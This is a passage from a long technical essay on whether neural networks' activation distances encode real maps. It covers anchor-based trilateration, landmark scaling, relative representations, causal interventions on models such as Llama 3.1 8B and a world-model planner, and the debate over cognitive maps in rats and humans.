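The order of a place's distances to the anchors also narrows down its position. A place that is closer to (0,3) than to (0,0) must have y above 1.5, and one closer to (0,0) than to (4,0) must have x below 2. Each comparison puts the place on one side of the line midway between two anchors. Three anchors can divide the plane into 6 regions and ten into as many as 916, though some of those extend far beyond the map. The square-root distortion doesn't affect this method. Arias-Castro suggests using a convex optimisation method by Davenport to place points from such rankings, but gives no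 guarantee of its accuracy.

### When only neighbourhoods are known

Neighbour lists don't contain the distances that trilateration needs, but a researcher can still estimate positions by holding the anchors at their true positions and repeatedly moving every other place to the average position of its neighbours. On the road with towns A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres, if A and D are anchors and the only links are A–B, B–C and C–D, the averaging puts B at 2.33 and C at 4.67. The order is correct, but the spacing is even because the links have no lengths. Making C an anchor too moves B to 1.5, closer to its true position at 1. The averaging also pulls every place inside the area that the anchors enclose, so some anchors need to be at the edges of the map.

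The researcher can also use anchors to estimate roughly how long the links are. If the shortest route between two anchors 400 kilometres apart has 40 links, each link in that area covers about 10 kilometres. With enough anchors, the researcher can estimate link lengths separately for crowded and empty regions. This partly corrects the distances in crowded regions, which link counts tend to exaggerate.

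If the neighbour graph falls into separate pieces, it does not determine where the pieces lie relative to one another or whether one is mirrored. Each piece then needs its own three anchors.

Chu and colleagues took a looser approach. They clustered locations by the similarity of a language model's hidden states, without giving the clustering algorithm any coordinates, and then checked whether the clusters formed compact regions on a map. Drawing that map requires the true position of every location, so the method can check neighbourhoods but can't recover positions. The prompts also contained coordinates as text, so the method isn't entirely free of geographic labels. Without spatial tuning, the clusters formed only weak horizontal and vertical bands, which Chu and colleagues think were probably caused by the coordinates in the prompts.

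### Noise and the placement of anchors

Badly placed anchors can turn small errors in distance into large errors in position. Suppose the distance from (1,2) to the anchor at (0,3) is 5% too long. The recovered y changes by only 0.03. If that anchor is instead at (2,0.1), almost on the line between the other two, the same 5% error changes y by 2.4 and puts the place on the wrong side of the line.

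Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. The term for errors in the distances is proportional to the typical error in the squared distances divided by the anchors' half-width, the smallest standard deviation of their positions in any direction. The half-width is 1.11 for the original anchors and 0.05 for the nearly collinear ones. Another term, for errors in the anchors' own positions, also grows as the half-width shrinks.

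The equations use squared distances, so the same error matters more for a distant anchor. An error of 1 kilometre changes the squared distance by about 20 square kilometres for an anchor 10 kilometres away and by about 200 for one 100 kilometres away. Distant anchors are even less reliable if activation distances level off at long range. A researcher could give them less weight, but would still need anchors in several directions around each place.

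De Silva and Tenenbaum proposed choosing the anchor points either at random or by starting from a random point and repeatedly adding the point farthest from all those already chosen. The second method takes more computation but spreads the anchor points out. They found random choice usually good enough. Arias-Castro and colleagues support this with a guarantee that, if places fill a disc evenly, 173 randomly chosen anchor points have at least a 95% chance of keeping half of the full set's half-width. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer will usually do.

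Another reason to choose anchors at random for maps of the world is that a calibration curve fitted only to famous capitals may fail for small towns, which appear much less often in a network's training text.

### Landmark scaling

Classical scaling on 39,585 places requires about 783 million distances. Landmark scaling runs classical scaling on a small subset of the places, the landmarks, and then locates every other place from its distances to them. With 100 landmarks, it needs about 4 million distances.

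Landmarks need not be anchors, because their positions come from the network's own distances and the researcher doesn't have to know where they are in the world. The finished layout has an arbitrary position, rotation and scale until anchors fix them.

The same shortcut works for on-manifold distances. Landmark Isomap finds the shortest routes only from each place to the landmarks, then scales and trilaterates as before. Arias-Castro and colleagues tested ordinary Isomap on a bent square with up to 1,000 points and found that its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of points, n, roughly halved the error. For an eight-dimensional shape, quadrupling the points reduced the error by less than a fifth.

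The guarantee for Isomap assumes that the surface unrolls into a flat region with no holes or deep bays. Places around the world break this assumption because few of them are in the oceans. Even if a network represented geography perfectly, the shortest route through linked places from Lisbon to New York might take a long detour, and the recovered Atlantic would then be too wide. Straight-line distances don't have this problem, though they have others if the layout is curved.

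### The full procedure

Together, these methods give a test of whether a network's distances contain a map:

1. Choose the layer, the token, the distance and the number of dimensions. Divide the places with known coordinates into anchors and held-out places.
2. Measure the activation distances, and plot those between anchors against the true distances. If the plot is curved, fit a calibration curve or use an ordinal embedding.
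3. Build a layout of all the places in two or three dimensions.
4. Use Procrustes alignment to fit the layout to the world, using only the anchors.
5. Measure how far each held-out place lands from its true position, in kilometres.
6. Shuffle which coordinates belong to which place and repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.

The held-out places are essential for testing the layout. Two anchors supply four coordinates, so an alignment with four adjustable numbers fits any two anchors perfectly, however bad the layout is. With three anchors, only two coordinates are left to check the fit.

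The shuffled control matters because a scaling program produces a layout from any table. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* includes a map made from a random matrix, and its points spread over the page as they would in any other map. With many shuffled anchors, the best alignment shrinks the layout towards the anchors' centre, so the control error should be close to the error from always guessing the middle of the map. A network that encodes only which continent each place is on can beat this. To test finer geography, the researcher can compare the network's error with the error from guessing the centre of the correct country.

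No published study appears to have run this whole procedure on a language model's activations, but several have done parts of it. The oldest, *Language encodes geographical information* (2009), used newspaper articles instead of a network's activations. It estimated the similarities between the 50 largest US cities from the articles and applied multidimensional scaling to them. The resulting coordinates correlated with true longitude and latitude.

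*A map of words* used direction words in place of anchors. For stations in several cities, *A map of words* defines a linguistic latitude as

cos(station, North) − cos(station, South)

and a linguistic longitude in the same way from "East" and "West". This fixes which way is north without using any place's coordinates, but the result has no unit. The researchers then regressed true latitude on it, with a separate slope and intercept for each city, so the true coordinates supplied the scale and the shift.

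*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) uses a similar procedure, though its target isn't geographic. It scales the distances between text embeddings of human values, such as those measured in psychological surveys, and uses Procrustes alignment to match the result to a layout based on human judgements. After alignment, the two axes had congruence coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. But these coefficients were calculated on the same points used for the alignment, so they are probably higher than they would be on held-out points.

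Tiblias and colleagues used held-out items and shuffled labels, and applied their method to cities as well as dates. In all three language models they tested, a sphere fitted the cities better than the alternatives, including a flat map. For Llama-3.2-3B, −log S was 2.29 for the sphere and 2.12 for the next best shape. If the logarithm is natural, the sphere's score means distances were typically off by about a third of their usual size. However, these scores measure a projection fitted to the cities' known coordinates, not the network's own layout.

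### Is this a probe in disguise?

Aligning a layout on anchors uses known coordinates, as training a probe does, so some of the geography in the result could come from the anchors. The number of adjustable values in the alignment limits how much.

| Method | Numbers fitted to known positions |
|---|---|
| Aligning a fixed planar layout | 4, and a reflection |
| Aligning a fixed three-dimensional layout | 7, and a reflection |
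| Aligning a planar layout that may also be stretched or skewed | 6 |
| Linear probe from 4,096 dimensions to two coordinates | 8,194 |
| Projection by Tiblias and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 9,216 |

The probe has 4,096 weights and a constant for each of the two coordinates, so it can usually fit any positions for up to 4,097 places exactly, including shuffled ones. The planar alignment can fit arbitrary positions exactly for only two places. If an alignment fitted on ten anchors puts thousands of held-out towns near their true positions, the information about those towns' relative positions must have come from the layout.

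The count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a ridge probe has less freedom than 8,194 independent numbers would give it, and a good held-out score protects against chance fits with either method. The more important difference is that an alignment must keep the layout's relative distances, whereas a probe can leave out whatever distorts them, such as the harbours in the four-towns example.

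The procedure also involves choices that don't appear in the table. A researcher might try 32 layers, two kinds of distance, activations with and without standardisation, and layouts in two and three dimensions. That makes 256 combinations, and the best of 256 chance results can look impressive. A calibration curve adds at least one more fitted number. Dropping components by hand, as with the first component of Gemma 2 2B, adds more choices. Searching the first 50 principal components for the two that look most like latitude and longitude means choosing among 1,225 pairs, which turns the procedure into a crude probe.

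The remedy is to make all these choices using only the anchors, and to look at the held-out places only once. The shuffled control should also repeat the entire search for each shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues did when searching over layers.

### Relative representations

Anchors have another use in machine learning, which is to make two networks comparable. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed list of anchors:

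r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_m))

Here x is the item's activation vector and a₁ to a_m are the anchors' activation vectors. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space changes the activation vectors but not r(x). If two networks differ only in these ways, every item has the same relative representation in both. An engineer can then train a classifier on one network's relative representations and use it with the other without retraining.

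Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 English words in two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 random words as anchors. The two raw vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0, as expected for spaces with unrelated axes. The relative representations averaged 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself.

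The neighbourhoods agreed less well. Moschella and colleagues compared each word's ten nearest neighbours using the Jaccard score, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The averages were 0.34 and 0.39, depending on the direction. Moschella and colleagues interpret 0.34 as an exact match 34% of the time, but it corresponds more naturally to lists of ten that share about five words.

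In that work an anchor is an item that both networks have processed, and the researcher does not need to know where it is in the world. The result, r(x), is a list of similarities to the anchors, not distances in kilometres. Trilateration can turn r(x) into a map only if the researcher knows the anchors' positions and can convert the similarities into distances. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) includes a related step, inverse relative projection, among fourteen methods based on matching items across networks. This step converts similarities back into coordinates in a network's activation space rather than positions in the world.

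The choice of anchors affected the results only slightly. Choosing each new anchor as far as possible from the others gave the best neighbour scores, but choosing them at random did nearly as well, which agrees with de Silva and Tenenbaum's experience with landmarks.

Two later papers change how similarity is measured. In 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced the cosine with the length of a path from the item to the anchor, measured by how much the network's output changes along it. Finding the shortest path is slow, so they measured the straight line through activation space instead. For 100 images from each of two standard collections, the lengths of the straight and shortest paths had Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 1.00. That is good enough for finding an item's closest match, but a Spearman correlation compares only the order of the distances, so anyone using them for trilateration would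 first have to calibrate them.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, argue that random anchors can be redundant and that cosine similarity discards the lengths of vectors and is sensitive to shifts. They replace single items with learned weighted averages of many items, which cancels some of the noise. They also use a different similarity:

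(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the mean of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. In one test, they trained an image classifier on relative representations from one network and applied it to those from another with a very different design. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 57 with the original method to 79. A classifier trained directly on the second network's own activations scored 82.

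This is a large improvement for transferring classifiers, but the new similarity is less suitable for testing maps. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels any stretching of the activation space. A layout of a country stretched to twice its true width would therefore have the same relative representation as an accurate one, so the similarities could match perfectly even though the distances were wrong.

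## Whether the network uses its own geometry

A probe, or a layout fitted to anchors, shows what an observer can compute from activation vectors, which may differ from what the network computes from them. The network's later layers multiply the vector by fixed weights, and a direction that those weights map to zero has no effect on the output. If a network stored the exact road positions of towns A, B, C and D along such a direction, a probe could recover them perfectly, but erasing them would not change the network's behaviour.

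Researchers therefore test whether the network uses its geometry by changing the activations partway through the computation, letting the remaining layers run, and comparing the outputs. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes patching, which tests whether restoring an activation at a chosen position affects the prediction, from steering, which tests whether modifying the activation can control the output.

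### What an intervention must show

A changed output is weak evidence by itself that a network uses its geometry, because almost any large edit damages a network. In a convincing test, the researcher predicts the new output and checks that a random edit of the same size doesn't produce it. The edited vectors should also stay close to ones the network normally produces, since its response to other vectors may reveal little about how it works.

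An edit can pass these checks without showing that distances matter. Suppose a researcher replaces B's activation vector with C's, and the network starts answering questions about B as if they were about C. This would also happen if the network looked up each town separately and the spacing of the vectors made no difference. A better test is to move B's vector halfway to C's, where there is no town. If the network uses position along the road, it should answer as it would for a place at 2 kilometres.

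Editing the geometry can also move behaviour in the opposite direction to the edit. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies MolmoBot, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. The angle of the robot's wrist follows an open arc in activation space. When the researchers rotated the stored angle once, the arm's next movement turned the wrist the opposite way by about a third of a degree per degree edited. When they kept the edit in place at every step, the wrist turned back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle. They concluded that the edit had changed the network's estimate of where the wrist was, and that the network was correcting for it.

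The same study found that the network represents the positions of the gripper and the target object each in a three-dimensional subspace whose geometry roughly matches the room's. But its main experiments only read these positions out, without editing them, so they don't show whether the network uses its most map-like geometry.

### Moving activations along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether a curve in activation space affects what a language model outputs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer the model from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points along a path between those two averages. They compared two paths:

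straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the activations at the two ends, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position along the curve into an activation vector.

The model's probability moved smoothly from each day to the next along the curve. On the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table shows how far the output probabilities were from the unedited model's, summed over the path.

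| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The comparison favours the curve in two ways. The straight-line edits replaced the whole activation vector, while the edits along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, so some of the strange outputs may come from losing other information. The curve also passes exactly through Wednesday's and Thursday's averages on the way to Friday, so we should expect the model to output those days in order. Testing a path of straight segments from each day to the next would show whether the curvature between days matters.

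Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, which avoids the second problem. They chose a sequence of natural output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The curve was also the better match in the other tasks, though less clearly for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

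Their closest case to a map is a 5-by-5 grid. They assigned unrelated words to its squares and gave the model a long random walk across it. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving the activations along one axis of this surface shifted the model's predictions along the matching axis of the grid, with little effect along the other.

The network that predicts video frames of a car gave the most extreme correlations with behaviour, 0.99 for on-manifold distances and 0.06 for straight-line ones. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated behaviour here from the activations themselves, as probabilities over positions based on each activation's distance to points on the fitted curve. The on-manifold distances and the behaviour therefore both come from the same curve, so a high correlation was likely whatever the network did with it. The 0.06 is still informative about the geometry, especially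 as a linear probe recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95.

The predicted images are better evidence that the network uses its geometry. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the car in the images climbed the hill smoothly. When they moved it along the straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to the end.

### A circle that the arithmetic does not use

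Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could get the same answer by rotating halfway round.

To show this, they took the part of the activation that carries the answer to a month question and patched it into an ordinary addition prompt. At layer 18, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and never output a month. Two questions with the answer March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers. On a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so the model must have been using something other than the circle at that stage.

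Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token before layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' steering results, because they made their edits at layer 28. The model's output depends on the circle at that layer, even though the arithmetic that produced the answer did not. A claim that a network uses its geometry therefore needs to specify the layer and the computation.

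*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in how models represent numbers on either side of a change in digit count. The geometry was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but patching there had almost no effect. The computation took place in earlier layers, where the geometry was still forming.

### Planning in two rooms

It is easier to test the importance of distances when a program outside the network explicitly uses them. LeWorldModel, a system from 2026, has an encoder that turns an image into a vector of 192 numbers and a predictor that estimates how an action will change that vector. A planning program imagines 300 sequences of actions, keeps the best 30, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It scores each sequence by

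cost = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

where ẑ is the predicted vector at the end of the sequence and z_goal is the vector for an image of the goal. The planner therefore relies on straight-line activation distance by design.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied this planner in TwoRoom, a simulated arena in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The planner reached 94% of goals set 25 frames ahead in a recording, but only 26% of those set 100 frames ahead. It planned just 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, so poor prediction wasn't the main cause of the drop.

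The activation distances were a much bigger problem:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean activation distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The overall correlation was 0.43. Activation distance barely changes beyond about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so the planner can reduce the quantity it minimizes by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the dot finished farther from the goal than it started. Yet a linear probe on the same vectors recovered position with a held-out R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units.

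Singh then replaced the planner's cost function and left the encoder and predictor unchanged. One new cost was the distance between the positions the probe decoded. The other came from a small network that learned, without position data, to predict how many frames apart two images in a recording were. The wall ratio in the table compares the cost for two places on opposite sides of the wall with the cost for two places equally far apart in the same room.

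| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance in the arena | Wall ratio | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned travel time | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

Learned travel time matches straight-line distance less well than decoded position does, but it adds about 24% for crossing the wall. The planner needs reachability, the number of steps from one place to another, because the dot has to go round through the door. Even if the activations were a perfect scale model of the arena, the distances between them would not reflect the detour around the wall.

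The planner also just needs to rank places correctly by their travel time to the goal. It only compares costs, so it would make the same choices if every travel time were replaced by its square root.

### How far the planning result extends

The improvement from 26% to 88% is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 88% and 98% is less certain. It is 44 versus 49 successes on the same 50 tasks, and an exact paired test would give a p-value of at least 0.06 whichever tasks failed. The case for reachability over straight-line distance therefore depends partly on the wall ratios.

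The ranking of the two new costs reversed on the weights LeWorldModel's developers released. The planner reached 14% of distant goals using activation distance, 70% using decoded position and 34% using learned travel time. Singh attributes the reversal to a less accurate predictor, which produced vectors unlike those the travel-time network had learned from. But the 34% came after that network had also been trained on predicted vectors, which removed most of the extra error. One possible explanation is that the planner searches thousands of candidates for the lowest cost, so it may find the few for which the travel-time network is badly wrong.

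Singh also compared four trained versions (checkpoints) of the model. Ranking them by success on distant goals gave the same order as ranking them by the rank correlation between activation distance and true distance. Two orderings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching by luck, and several training settings differed between the checkpoints. The study covers only one environment, and each checkpoint comes from a single training run.

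The distant goals are also unusual. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same model, explains that the recordings last at most 101 frames. A goal 100 frames ahead therefore exists only in recordings where the agent collecting the data ran out of time.

Two later studies extend the result to other environments. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has the planner minimise distance along the manifold, estimated from a neighbour graph as in Isomap. This raised the success rate from 27% to 95% on the farthest TwoRoom goals, from 81% to nearly 100% on a simulated two-jointed arm, and by about 15 percentage points on two tasks that involve moving objects. Using this distance still helped when a simulator replaced the predictor, so it wasn't merely compensating for prediction errors.

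You and colleagues did this without coordinates or travel times, which suggests that the activations already contained information about reachability. The dot can never be inside the wall, so a route through neighbouring vectors from one room to the other should normally go through the door.

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, trained a distance using only the order of events. Given one moment in a recording and two later ones, the earlier of the two had to be closer to the starting moment. Across four environments, average success rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, with three random seeds for each. They also shortened the planning horizon in one environment, but the averages without that environment are almost the same, 32.9% and 62.9%. This supports the idea that a planner can work well with a distance that has the right order but no fixed scale.

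In all these studies, however, people chose the cost function and wrote the planning program. The experiments show which distances are useful for planning, but not whether a network would use them without such a program.

### Editing coordinates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes left open whether language models use the coordinates they contain. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested this on two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude, and then repeatedly adjusted a city's activation vector h to reduce the probe's error:

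h ← h − ∂(probe error)/∂h

Reversing the sign makes the error larger. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-Neo name the country in which each city is located. Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so more accurate coordinates could hardly help. The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80 steps of increasing error can push a vector far outside its normal range, where the model might fail for reasons unrelated to geography.

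In a more informative test, they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. These scores came from a separate classifier trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions. The edit may also have changed a general feature for South America rather than a position on a map. The experiment shows that directions related to location have some influence, but not that the model uses distances between cities.

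### The goal compass in the Manhattan model

Beckmann and colleagues have stronger evidence from the network that learned taxi routes through Manhattan. They found a plane in its activation space, which they call the goal compass, where the angle gives the direction from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction at every move, the taxi's overall direction over the next 12 moves differed from the chosen one by a median of 18 degrees.

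For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut the share of trips that reached the goal from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane left the success rate at 94%. This is good evidence that the network uses the compass to navigate.

Beckmann and colleagues also edited the taxi's position by subtracting the vector for its current intersection and adding the vector for another one. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that leads from the new intersection to the goal. It never made that move without the edit. When they used the vectors of random intersections instead, it made that move in 8% of cases.

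These edits would also work if each intersection had an arbitrary vector, so they don't show that the network uses the layout of the intersections. A linear probe can read latitude and longitude from the intersection vectors almost perfectly, but Beckmann and colleagues say they did not show that the network causally uses this layout.

Coordinates would be an efficient source for the compass's directions. The network distinguishes 4,516 intersections, which form over 20 million ordered pairs, so storing a direction for each pair would take a lot of space. But the network could instead store rough directions between neighbourhoods, which might be accurate enough to explain the results.

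A researcher could test this by moving the taxi's stored position along the direction the probe reads as north and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. If the destination is 1 kilometre east and the edit moves the taxi 1 kilometre north, the compass should turn from east to south-east. Random edits of the same size shouldn't turn it in any consistent direction.

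## Which level justifies the word map

The Manhattan network steers by a direction to its goal, and a linear probe can read street positions from its activations, but nobody has shown that it computes the direction from those positions. Whether to say it has a map depends partly on what a map has to preserve. Psychologists have argued about this since 1948, when Edward Tolman proposed that rats learn mazes by forming a "cognitive map". Some require exact distances, while others think a record of which places connect is enough. Preserving only the ranking of distances is a standard between these two. Some philosophers think the standard a system meets matters less than how it uses its layout.

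### How maps differ from sentences and pictures

Camp (2018) acknowledges in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that an extremely long sentence could describe a map point by point. Camp therefore looks for the difference in how maps and sentences work, including how people get information out of them and what happens when one part changes. Sentences are hierarchical, since clauses can sit inside other clauses and predicates apply to names, whereas maps are flat and holistic. Moving one town on a map changes its distance and direction to every other town at once, but someone who kept the same facts as sentences would have to rewrite them one by one.

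Unlike pictures, maps can use marks that don't look like what they stand for, such as a cross for a church. Camp's earlier *Thinking with maps* (2007) argued that maps could be extended to express negation and other logical relations.

A network with a separate yes-or-no feature for each country is closer to a list of sentences than to a map. But researchers can easily find holism in activation vectors when they measure the distances themselves, because moving any vector changes its distance to all the others. The better test is whether the network's answers change together. If an edit moves Belgium's vector towards Spain's, the network's answers about Belgium's distance from France, Poland and Norway should all change consistently.

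Camp's account doesn't settle which level a map needs. Camp gives the example of a seating chart as a very simple map, which people use mainly to find out who sits next to whom.

### The case for exact distances

The strict view rests on shortcuts. Its argument has four premises:

1. An animal with a map can take a novel shortcut, a direct path it has never travelled between two places it knows.
2. To set out on that path, it needs the direction and distance from one place to the other.
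3. A layout with exact distances and angles supplies both for every pair of places.
4. No weaker layout does.

Tolman contrasted narrow "strip maps", which amount to a route, with comprehensive ones. *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, on the site Mapping as Process, quotes him as saying that the difference appears only when something changes after the rat has learned the maze. Warren's *Non-Euclidean navigation* (2019) traces how the idea became stricter. In 1978 O'Keefe and Nadel argued that flexible navigation requires a Euclidean framework, and in 1990 Gallistel described how an animal could fill one in. The animal tracks its position by adding up its movements from home (path integration). When it sees a landmark, it adds the landmark's direction and distance to its own position and stores the resulting coordinates.

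With coordinates, a shortcut can be found by subtraction. If the bakery is at (2,5) and the station at (6,2), the way from the bakery to the station is 4 kilometres east and 3 south, or 5 kilometres in a straight line. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2021) quotes Langille and Gallistel's definition of a map as a set of vectors in two or three dimensions, together with the operations on vectors that navigation needs, such as this subtraction. Taken literally, this definition excludes a language model unless its layout of places occupies just two or three of its thousands of dimensions.

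The philosopher Michael Rescorla also distinguishes maps from sentences, on the grounds that maps have a geometrical form and sentences have a logical one. This only partly supports the strict view, because a geometrical form need not include exact distances.

The strict view, which requires exact distances, excludes most atlases because no flat map of the world preserves all distances. Mercator's map makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is really about 14 times larger. Its formula is published, however, so anyone can convert positions on the sheet back into positions on the globe. Defending the strict view on this ground changes the standard from exact distances to distances that a known rule can correct. For a network, the researcher would have to state the rule in advance.

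The evidence is also a problem. In 1946 Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered twelve alleys. According to Warren, 36% of the rats took the most direct alley, but a lamp had marked the food throughout, so they could have headed for the light. When people point to places they know but can't see, their average error ranges from 20 to 100 degrees across studies. People also judge the distance from a landmark to an ordinary place to be shorter than the distance back.

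Defenders answer that a map can be noisy or distorted and still be a map. Warren complains that they haven't said how much error would prove them wrong.

### The maze with wormholes

Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, tried to get round this difficulty by testing people in a place that no consistent map could represent. People wore a headset and walked freely through a virtual hedge maze in a 12-metre-square area, with a home position and eight objects. One version of the maze was ordinary, and the other had two "wormholes", which carried people 6 or 10 metres across the maze and turned it 90 degrees around them without any visible jump.

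Everyone explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from home to each object. These practice paths avoided the wormholes, so they showed each object's true position relative to home. Some people then had to find routes between objects. Others reached the first object, where the hedges vanished, and had to walk straight to where they remembered the second.

In the experiment, Warren and colleagues compared three hypotheses: a consistent map, a plain record of links, and a labelled graph. A labelled graph is a network of places and paths with a rough length for each path and a rough angle at each junction. The lengths and angles need not be consistent with each other, and there is no common coordinate system.

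| Hypothesis | Learning the wormhole maze | Choice of route | Direction of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent map | Harder than the ordinary maze | Shorter routes preferred | Towards the object's true position |
| Links only | No harder | No preference | Random |
| Labelled graph | No harder | Shorter routes preferred | Skewed by the wormholes |

Someone with a labelled graph can work out a shortcut by adding up the distances and turns of a known route. If they remember walking 3 metres from the bookcase, turning left 90 degrees and walking 4 metres to the cactus, the direct path is 5 metres long and starts 53 degrees to the left of the first leg. If the remembered route goes through a wormhole, the calculated direction is wrong, and in this maze the expected error was 45 degrees.

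| Measure | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Trials on which people took the wormhole route, or the matching route in the ordinary maze | 28% | 84% |
| Average route length | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
| Average shortcut error | 4° | 37° |
| Departure of the return shortcut from the exact opposite direction | 9° | 75° |
| Spread of one person's shortcuts | 28° | 30° |

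The return shortcuts are the most informative result. If A and B each have one position, the direction from B to A is opposite to the direction from A to B. In the wormhole maze, the two directions were 75 degrees away from being opposite, and the labelled graph predicted 90. No participant reported noticing anything odd about the space.

In a second experiment, 11 people walked from one starting object towards an object near a wormhole exit and towards its neighbours on either side. In 66% of 44 cases, the object near the exit swapped places with one of its neighbours, so even the order of directions was wrong. Given how much individual walks varied, chance errors would probably cause about 15% of such swaps, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

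Each test had a small group of about ten people. Warren and colleagues also left out 13 of the 52 people who started the first experiment because they did not learn the maze in time, so the results describe fairly good navigators. These results are strong evidence against an accurate map of the laboratory floor, but a distorted map is harder to rule out.

### A distorted map or a graph

Warren and colleagues considered a distorted map but rejected it because a map gives each object one position, and people seemed to put the same object in two. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, replied that these are two positions on the laboratory floor, and that a sufficiently warped map could merge them. They built a labelled graph of the maze, including the paths through the wormholes, and searched for the flat layout that best fitted its lengths and angles. They then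 compared people's shortcuts both with straight lines in the flat layout and with sums along routes in the graph.

| | Average error, labelled graph | Average error, flat layout |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −12.4° | −15.3° |
| Second experiment | 5.7° | 2.4° |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although with 10 or 11 people a moderate difference could easily have been missed. Baumann and Mallot also report that a standard index for comparing models strongly favours the flat layout, but almost all of this advantage comes from the index's penalty for each parameter. The labelled graph has 80 more parameters, which with ten people adds 80 × ln(10), or 184.2 points, and the total difference in the first experiment is 184.3. This penalty seems unjustified, because Baumann and Mallot took the labels from the maze and calculated the layout from the labels, without fitting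 either to people's answers. Their search also found two flat layouts, and they report the one that matched people's shortcuts better, although it fitted the maze worse.

McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, offer different evidence for maps. Half of their 64 participants walked between two virtual rooms that secretly overlapped by a metre, so the rooms were larger inside than the space that held them. Afterwards they arranged the rooms' objects on a screen. Their arrangements fitted an ordinary layout they had never seen (average R² of 0.86) better than the one they had walked through (0.75). They also placed each room's objects in nearly a square, with a width-to-depth ratio of 0.95 instead of the true 1.31.

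The drawing task may have encouraged this, because it showed the floor from above and invited people to divide it into two separate rooms. The pointing test gives weaker support. For some questions, the correct direction in the overlapping rooms was nearly opposite to the one in the ordinary layout. People who relied on the ordinary layout should have been wrong by almost 180 degrees, but the average error was 82 degrees, close to the 90 expected from random pointing.

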